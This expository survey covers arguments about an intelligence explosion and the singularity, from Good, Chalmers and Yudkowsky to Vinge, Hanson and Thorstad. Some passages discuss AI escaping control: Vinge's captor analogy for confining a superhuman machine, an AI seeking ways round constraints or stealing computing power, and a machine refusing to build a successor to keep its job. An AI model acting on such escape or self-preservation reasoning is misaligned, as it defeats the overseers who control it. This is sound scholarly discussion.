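It follows that there will be AI++. Each step carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. A lack of the capacity itself doesn't count, so the qualification doesn't make the argument trivially true.

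Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he notes that people can usually improve a program or a learning method once they have it. He admits that some ways of creating intelligence can't be improved like this. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't learn to produce geniuses that way. Brain simulation has the same problem, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain, although such copies could help researchers find a method that can be improved.

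Good left the gap at the third premise, and Chalmers fills it with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent again. At that rate, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for long enough to reach superintelligence.

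His main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that small differences in ability among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Turing helped to create the computer, he says, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This example shows at most that one difference in ability mattered greatly for one invention. For the thesis to hold, gains in ability would have to lead to similarly large gains in design at dozens of steps in a row, on problems that may get harder as the machines improve.

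The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that can improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities people care about that increase with it. If machines became extraordinary programmers but no better at science or at making peace, the explosion would be much less interesting.

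Chalmers sorts the things that could prevent an explosion into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles*: humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains may diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles*: the ability that improves itself may bring few other abilities with it.
- *Manifestation obstacles*: people or machines may be able to continue but be stopped by disasters or shortages, or choose not to.

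He thinks the most likely defeater is a choice not to continue. People might ban the research, or a machine might decide that creating a successor was not in its interests. Good had considered the second possibility after reading a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good thought the difficulty would disappear if the machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

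The paper drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each new machine as better than its designer by at least a fixed amount, so the gains cannot shrink toward zero. That leaves it unclear whether anyone could build the next machine in the series, which Chalmers agrees is the key issue. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, on which he thinks his case may largely depend. Thorstad (2022) later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

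Chalmers also repeats a parody that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, yet nobody expects such an explosion, because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and human brains can learn only so much. Machines may escape those limits because their designers can change the hardware and the learning method, but someone still has to show that they do, since Good's three-sentence argument doesn't.

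Chalmers argues that even if the gains in intelligence run out, speed and numbers could still produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what the hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a system could change the world very quickly even if none of its thoughts were beyond a human genius.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

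Chalmers's thesis is one possible answer to the question of how much further improvement each improvement brings. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes this the central question and calls this amount the return on cognitive reinvestment. A system reinvests when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and so becomes more intelligent.

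He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor built by humans, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started up at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

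In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for fourteen doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. The level grew so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been only 0.9946. If the neutrons that came out at once had given a *k* of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

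Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, and *k* for AI can't be inferred from uranium. But the example separates two questions that Good didn't distinguish: whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and how long the next one takes. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory would resemble the slow pile, whereas one that could rewrite its own software might go through many rounds of improvement before anyone had time to react. Yudkowsky also notes that an AI that wanted to improve would look for ways round anything that held it back, whereas the uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out.

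He then describes three possible outcomes. In the first, which he calls an intelligence fizzle, *k* is below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. If the return on work equals its natural logarithm, a thousand units bring the AI about 6.91 units. Reinvesting those raises the return only to about 6.915, and further rounds add practically nothing. In this world, a machine as clever as von Neumann might contribute much less than he did, because earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

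Chess gives this outcome some support. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in its rating. But a fixed gain in rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by a fixed factor, so each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by about the same amount. Returns diminish when measured by rating but are proportionate when measured by odds, which is the measurement problem that Chalmers ran into. Yudkowsky adds that chess programs had recently improved much faster through better algorithms than through better hardware.

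In the second outcome, an intelligence combustion, *k* is slightly above 1 and growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. In the third, an intelligence explosion, *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The first AI to reach that point rewrites its software and buys or steals far more computing power. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build molecular factories, which make even faster computers.

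Yudkowsky's case for the third outcome begins with human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains doesn't seem to have become exponentially harder. People then invented farming, science and computers, but they could never use these inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so he expects it to improve much faster than people have.

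The point about reinvestment is a good reason not to project human growth rates onto AI. The point about evolution is weaker, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of it incredibly oversimplified. Natural selection works differently from engineering, and its record up to the human level doesn't show how hard the next improvements would be.

### One system or the whole economy

The combustion outcome is roughly Robin Hanson's view, although Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had argued about it at length in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world that its system would determine what happened next. Hanson thought this very unlikely, and expected AI to speed up growth across an economy of many people and firms.

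In a 1998 model, Hanson worked out what would happen if people could copy human brains into computers and so produce skilled workers as easily as they produce machines. He concluded that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. But no single copy would matter much in such an economy. Hanson argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many people, who trade with and imitate one another, so it is hard for anyone to keep a large lead. Growth rates rose enormously when farming and industry began, but no single village or factory took over the world.

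Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model leaves out the central element of an intelligence explosion, an agent smarter than a human. He also thought the precedents were misleading, because the farmers and factory owners of the past had the same kind of brain as their rivals and could not redesign it, however successful they became. If an AI can redesign itself, it may make most of its progress on its own and have little need to trade.

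Hanson's precedents involve minds that stayed the same, so Yudkowsky has a reason to discount them. But this leaves him with no precedents, and his argument then rests on an estimate of *k*, which nobody had measured. The two men also disagreed about how easily rivals could copy each advance, which depends on secrecy and theft as much as on the nature of intelligence.

The faster capability grows, the bigger the advantage a head start gives. Suppose one project is three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times more capable. So a very fast explosion makes it much easier for one system to dominate, but only if its rivals can't quickly copy what it has done.

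Hanson also thought that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because better education and culture would eventually make people far more intelligent anyway. IQ scores were rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this rate would add only 90 points in 300 years. He said that people might then surpass every genius so far, but they would not be as far above us as we are above mice.

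Participants in these debates call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A hard takeoff is sudden, perhaps taking days or weeks, and a soft one is gradual. Yudkowsky's third outcome is a hard takeoff, and Hanson's economy is closer to a soft one, even though it would grow extremely fast by present standards.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that an explosion may well happen, but expects a gradual takeoff first. He argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is only fairly good at it, and companies will use it. His test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this gradual takeoff would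 be faster than any growth on record.

Fermi's pile shows how a process with a threshold can start gradually. Suppose that each improvement people make to AI leads machines to make a further improvement *k* times as large, which leads to another *k* times as large as that, and so on. If *k* is 0.5, total progress is twice what people achieve alone. At 0.9 it is ten times as much, and at 0.99 it is a hundred times. So progress can become very fast while *k* is still below 1 and people still have to start every chain. Similarly, each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level climbed and then settled at a new height, until they pulled it out far enough that the level kept climbing. Whether people would get years of warning or none depends on how quickly *k* rises, and a single discovery that raised it sharply could skip most of the gradual part.

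### Software, chips and factories

Most of these arguments treat self-improvement as a single loop, but people improve AI in several ways, some much slower than others. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) identify three loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips. They expect AI to take over this work in that order, because software research happens entirely on computers, while chip-making requires physical work throughout a long supply chain. Each loop would add to the ones before it, so they describe three types of explosion.

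| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Estimated chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to put new designs into production and make enough chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and the number of chips | Years to build new chip factories | About 90% |

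Progress accelerates, in their sense, if each advance in capability takes less time than the one before. The percentages are judgements based partly on how much past research has achieved for a given effort, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and his co-authors would still call it an intelligence explosion if replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster once, and it then continued at the new speed without accelerating further. This is a weaker claim than Good's.

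An intelligence explosion could still happen if the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, because better chips could restart the loop by giving researchers more computing power. The full-stack loop hardly needs Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If robots can build everything required to make more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones without being any cleverer. If they also improve their own design even slightly, growth accelerates, unless raw materials become harder to obtain faster than the robots improve. But such a loop would take years to get going, which makes it a poor fit for a hard takeoff.

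The three types also differ in how far they could go. The paper measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. It estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion before reaching physical limits, better chips by a further million, and more chips by another hundred thousand, or far more if industry could capture all the sun's energy from space. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, the software gains alone would equal about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. These figures are rough, and the recent relationship between capabilities and effective compute may well not hold over such a long range, but they suggest that even the largest software explosion would be finite.

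Davidson and colleagues quote Good's three sentences and, like Chalmers and Yudkowsky, stop just before his condition that the machine be docile. Good worried about whether people could control the machine, while Davidson and colleagues, in their Forethought paper, consider which people would have power. A software explosion would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, much as Yudkowsky imagined one project pulling ahead. An AI-technology explosion would give some power to countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely across industry, as Hanson expected, and might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and lighter regulation.

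## The view that nobody can predict past greater-than-human intelligence

Much of the debate about takeoff consists of forecasts. Davidson and his co-authors name the countries that an explosion would favour, and Yudkowsky describes what an early superintelligence would order from a laboratory. Vinge doubted that anyone could make such forecasts, and his doubt came from writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. He then tried to write about the first amplified human. The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website about making AI pursue the goals people intend, opens with his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is smarter than any human, but has to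 invent the character's ideas with a human brain.

### Four routes and a date

In 1993 Vinge turned this problem for novelists into a claim about history. Vinge (1993) begins *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the NASA symposium version of his essay, by forecasting that people will have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he adds, "the human era will be ended." He lists four ways in which it could happen:

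- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the first three all require better computer hardware, so the routes are less independent than they look.

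He expected progress to become much faster afterwards, and explained why with an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to new problems little faster than natural selection, which has to test every change on living creatures. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals.

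The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. So Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the trend in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That meant between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly Vinge's range. But some participants thought single neurons might do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times too weak.

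Vinge's earlier date was right, and his later one looks much more reasonable than it did for most of the years in between. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. But they also stated falsehoods confidently when they did not know a fact, and people still decided what to build and whether to release it. Vinge predicted the creation of an intellect generally greater than ours, followed by the end of human control over progress. That had not happened, with four years left before his later date.

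The forecast may be hard to judge even in 2030. Machines have passed people in one ability after another, at chess in the 1990s and at some research mathematics only in 2026, whereas Vinge wrote as if they would cross a single threshold. A machine can be superhuman in several fields for years while people remain in charge. If this continues, observers may never agree on when machines surpassed human intelligence, and "shortly after" will have no clear starting point.

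Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the design of more complicated chips, and hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computers would become very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall around then, because faster chips ran too hot. But designers used more processors in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

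### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge calls a human-level mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would also be better in some other way, which he admits is hard to describe. He illustrates the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of its thoughts would add up to any human insight.

Even so, Vinge thought speed alone would make a machine impossible to confine. Eric Drexler, who popularised atom-by-atom manufacturing, had argued that people could lock up superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Every minute of the captors' time would give the prisoner nearly two years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He also rejected building rules into the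 machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted machines, and competition would then favour the dangerous ones.

The story of the captors shows that the prisoner would have plenty of time to look for a way out, but not that every prison has one. However, captors who want useful answers must at least let the prisoner send them out.

A mind that only thinks faster than a human is easier to predict than one that thinks better, because people can guess what a sped-up human researcher would achieve in a year by asking what researchers might achieve in a century. They have no such guide to the second kind of mind, which Vinge calls strong superhumanity. He expects its central feature to be communication at rates far beyond speech or writing. Such minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem.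 He thinks our ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume separate, unchanging individuals.

The possibility that minds could merge and split is a better reason to expect strangeness than greater intelligence alone. People predict one another largely by assuming that everyone has one body, one memory and a lasting interest in their own survival. Minds that kept merging and splitting would violate those assumptions even if none of them was more intelligent than a human.

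### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought researchers should take the human-computer route, which he called intelligence amplification, much more seriously. He believed it was very likely much easier than pure AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind, so building on that mind ought to be easier than working out what it is and constructing a replacement. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

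He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, designing software to make a group more effective than its individual members, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He also considered direct links to the brain, which even at 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes with extreme precision.

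Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, since people would take part in what followed, but he could not convince himself that it was. He thought amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved as rivals over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

So far AI has been the easier route. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played the first public match between human-computer teams in 1998. For some years a good team could beat the best program playing alone, but programs have since improved so much that a human partner now adds little. The Internet has not become intelligent itself, but it helped to produce AI because the text people put on it was used to train language models.

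### Why a smarter mind might be unpredictable

Vinge's essay relies on analogies and doesn't set out the case for unpredictability step by step. The boldest version of that case needs a premise from Yudkowsky (2007) and runs as follows.

1. To know what a smarter mind will do, you must be at least as smart yourself.
2. Minds smarter than any human will shape the future.
3. So no human can know what that future will be like.

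People usually support the first step with an example from chess. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so when they built it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the surer they could be that it would win. Arbital calls it "Vingean uncertainty" when people become less sure of what an agent will do and more sure of the result.

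Suppose that on every turn you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you thought. So you know something important about Deep Blue that your forecasts of its individual moves don't include.

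This defeats the argument as stated, because the first premise is roughly true of particular choices, while the conclusion is about everything that will happen. The premise fails even for particular choices in some simple cases. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence can do no better than draw against a person who knows the best play.

Everyone knows that a chess program is trying to win, but the designers of a more general machine may be unsure of its goal. If so, they cannot forecast the result by assuming that the machine will succeed. Arbital offers a partial answer by arguing that competent minds leave recognisable traces. A person who found a huge alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Nearly any goal requires energy and materials, so people can expect a capable mind to acquire them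 and use them well.

Another limit is that people can correctly predict that a machine will achieve its goal without knowing what else it will change along the way. Someone who is sure that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know which pieces will be left on the board. The chess example hides this limit because the remaining pieces don't matter once the game is won. But if people asked a superhuman machine to eliminate a disease, they would need to know what else it would change, even if they were right that it would succeed.

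The problem would affect machines too. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that an AI designing a more intelligent successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. An intelligence explosion would involve a long series of such decisions, each made by a mind that could not predict its successor's actions in detail.

### The critics of 1998

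The discussion Hanson organised in 1998 was the most thorough test of Vinge's idea. Vinge noticed that the commentators mostly accepted that someone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, which most people who heard his argument doubted. They objected instead to his claim that the results would be unknowable.

Bostrom, who had listed unpredictability as one of three separate claims, thought it a mistake to make it part of the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that it is a very strong claim, because it means that people do not know what the world will be like afterwards and have no way of finding out. They would then have no reason to try to steer towards a good outcome, because they could not tell what effect any present action would have.

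Bostrom then listed what he thought people could foresee. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And since people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would determine how it shaped the world. He suggested that the future has a small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that the creators might plausibly choose. Once on a track, the world would move towards the state that maximised what those values favoured.

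Bostrom accepted that people might know the general course of the future and still not know much about the outcome. Even if they knew that a superintelligence aimed to create as much pleasure as possible, they might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or imagine what living in the resulting world would be like.

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is his assumption that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. In 1998 this seemed a reasonable simplification. But engineers now train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, and they can't yet reliably check what goals the training produced. The creators' intentions are therefore a much poorer guide to the future than he hoped. His practical point still holds, because people who influence a machine's goals also make its effects easier to foresee.

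Yudkowsky's contribution to the same discussion shows what can go wrong when people give up on prediction. He said he could not model what would happen after the singularity, but he was confident it would be good. He argued that superintelligences would be better than humans at working out what is right, and that if they exterminated people they would have compelling reasons. This is a very optimistic forecast about their motives. Bostrom's comment contained the answer to it, since he saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that nobody would have a reason to build one. Yudkowsky later abandoned his view.

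People may also be able to influence an outcome they cannot predict. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", at which a tiny difference in the cause makes a huge difference to the result. He compared such a point to a ridge between two valleys, where an imperceptible movement decides which valley a traveller ends up in. Vinge similarly wrote that small things can start the largest avalanche, though it may not be clear what the right nudge is. On Maxwell's ridge, people can affect the outcome but may not know in which direction they are pushing. Vinge's avalanche is closer to this case than to the complete ignorance to which Bostrom's objection applies.

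The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could say that it was very likely. Calling the future wholly unpredictable means that nobody has grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than another, which Nielsen found ridiculous. He added that physics rules out some futures. It appears that no machine, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using principles known since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. These limits are reliable, but they don't answer most of what people want to know about the future.

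Vinge and his supporters often said that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish or insects. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, asked how well insects cope with humans. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he considered whether their behaviour works. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom try to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have done very well by living close to humans. An insect's built-in model of the world successfully predicts people in the few respects that matter to the insect. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

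His examples, however, are cases where prediction works. A moth that circles a street lamp until exhausted also has a built-in model of the world, which worked well until people put up lamps. Insects can predict humans who behave like other large animals but fail when people do something new, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to do new things constantly.

Hanson also objected to the comparison with goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can, and have developed sciences of mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand and manage things that no single member could. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap between humans and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a lot, not between a computer and a wristwatch. He thought an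 open-minded human could follow anything such a mind did, given enough time and data.

The difficulty is how long the understanding takes. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message to the Extropians' list, concedes this with its own example. An early Intel processor could in principle break the codes of a far more advanced chip, but if the codes changed every day, each solution would come too late to be useful. The message insists that this would still be understanding, which may be enough for a historian, but a forecaster has to finish before the event.

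The same message contains the objection that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898 either, so a limit on foresight is nothing new. Others on the list added that the limit depends on the observer and moves forward as people learn more. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman might see it that way, but he expected a change as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, too great for people's ordinary flexibility to absorb. He also doubted that someone who passed the limit would still be the same person. He compared this to an embryo developing into a child, which it would be odd to describe as the embryo seeing a little further.

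Anders Sandberg separated three ideas that people were calling the singularity: what he called the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable; the inflexion point, when progress is fastest; and the prediction horizon. The last two also appear in the Extropians' FAQ. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous, because people who believed in it tended to end discussions by declaring that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards. They then felt helpless and stopped inquiring.

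In his later survey, Sandberg allows that either the arrival of superhuman intelligence or rapid change alone could cause a prediction horizon. Suppose a forecaster can usefully see twenty years ahead, and progress becomes a hundred times faster. The same amount of change then takes about ten weeks. The forecaster understands the world as well as before, but has little time to act on the forecast.

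### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible and would make progress harder to understand, a milder view than many of his readers held. He still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable in the strong sense, but admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that any human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way.

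He had even begun to find Hanson's view more plausible. Most of what happens in a human brain is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part not much deeper than a person's and an extraordinarily good "intuition" that coordinated vast amounts of information. People could imagine such a mind fairly easily, but they could not reproduce its hunches.

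Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used the word "unknowable" to silence discussion. Vinge didn't quite do so, but he said he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if takeoff was gradual. Brand, in *Vernor Vinge*, summarises a later talk in which Vinge still said that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable.

Vinge also ranked his expectations, while remarking that it was foolish to bet. On 15 September 1998 Vinge gave this order, from most to least likely:

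1. A very hard takeoff from networks of many small computing devices.
2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large systems.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually come to form a single global organism.

Vinge had moved away from his essay's view that amplifying human intelligence was the easier route. The hard takeoff he put first has not happened, though a sudden takeoff could still follow. Advanced AI has so far come from a few companies with enormous data centres and has improved over several years.

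The possibility in second place led Vinge to imagine a law under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that a thousandfold improvement in computers would bring just ten small, equal gains. To tell whether this was happening, he suggested watching how programmers worked. If they kept designing every step of their systems, he would bet on stagnation. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms used for animals. Neural networks, which learn from examples and which researchers now study rather like organisms, began to overtake older methods about fourteen years after his forecast.

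Hanson was not satisfied. He had chosen Vinge's version of the singularity to avoid what he called "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". He accepted that the future would be "qualitatively less understandable", since few people would deny that their descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine. But he disputed Vinge's timing, and when Vinge did not defend it in detail, Hanson gave up on the concept as too vague to discuss. Yudkowsky, who believed in the singularity, had also said that the concept was too abstract to debate without a specific model.

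### The form of the horizon that survives

Hanson was right that "less understandable" is too vague to test, but the debate supports the more definite claim that people can't foresee in detail how a much smarter mind will reach its goals, though they can often foresee that it will reach them if they know the goals and the mind is able enough. They can also rule out anything physically impossible, and expect most such minds to want resources. These forecasts leave out side effects, which may matter more to people than the goal.

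How far ahead people can predict therefore depends on the question. A forecast that extends past trends in human behaviour becomes unreliable early, because it assumes that humans are still making the decisions. A forecast based on a machine's goals can reach much further, but only as far as people know those goals. Vinge gives good reasons to be less confident in any detailed picture of life after superintelligence, including the pleasant ones, but no good reason to treat all such pictures as equally likely. The people who build the machines can improve their foresight by finding out what goals their systems have before making them more capable.

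## The view that there will be no singularity

The strongest case against a singularity is that even if machines surpass people, runaway growth would not follow. The AI researcher Toby Walsh took this position in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to do much of the programming themselves, slowly and painfully. The philosopher David Thorstad has given the fullest version of the case. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours.

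The significance of a sceptic's argument depends on which growth rate it disputes. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the same increase takes just under eighteen months, and intelligence becomes infinite at eighteen months. An argument that refutes Bostrom's model may not rule out steady doubling, which would still lead to superintelligence.

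### The burden of proof

Many quantities grow very fast for a time and then level off. Thorstad therefore starts by assigning a low probability to a long period of explosive growth. Thorstad says that those who predict such growth must give many excellent reasons to raise that probability, and that showing the growth is physically possible is not enough.

This is reasonable, but the evidence needed depends on how much growth someone predicts. Thorstad wants evidence for growth that would leave machines as far above people as people are above mice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" for a smaller change, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. A short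 burst of very rapid progress would meet the paper's definition even if it ended far below the level Thorstad has in mind, so predicting one requires less evidence.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

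The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. Productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, a constant number of researchers would produce constant exponential growth.

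Bloom and colleagues' main example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which means growth of about 35 percent a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 6.8 percent a year. For crop yields, they find that research productivity has declined by about 5 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

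Much of this decline depends on how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They count one idea as raising output by a fixed percentage, so later ideas have to add much more in absolute terms. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips became about 32 million times denser over 25 doublings, so it is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more researchers than going from one to two. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for an intelligence explosion, which needs at least exponential growth.

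The decline isn't always steady. According to MIT Sloan, the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Ideas may therefore get easier to find for a time in a young field, but this is no reason to expect the trend to last.

Thorstad argues, correctly, that automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because good ideas run out whoever is looking for them. But better chips can run more automated researchers, whereas companies have to hire human ones. To keep chips improving by 35 percent a year, the industry needed about 7 percent more researchers each year. If those researchers had been programs running on the chips, and their number had grown as fast as chip density, the workforce would have grown five times as fast as it needed to, and progress would have sped up.

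The example is simplified, since denser chips do not automatically provide more researchers, and researchers working at the same time may repeat one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a growth model that accounts for both this duplication and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In its conservative scenario, total research effort grows about fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches human researchers, while American research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year since the 1930s.

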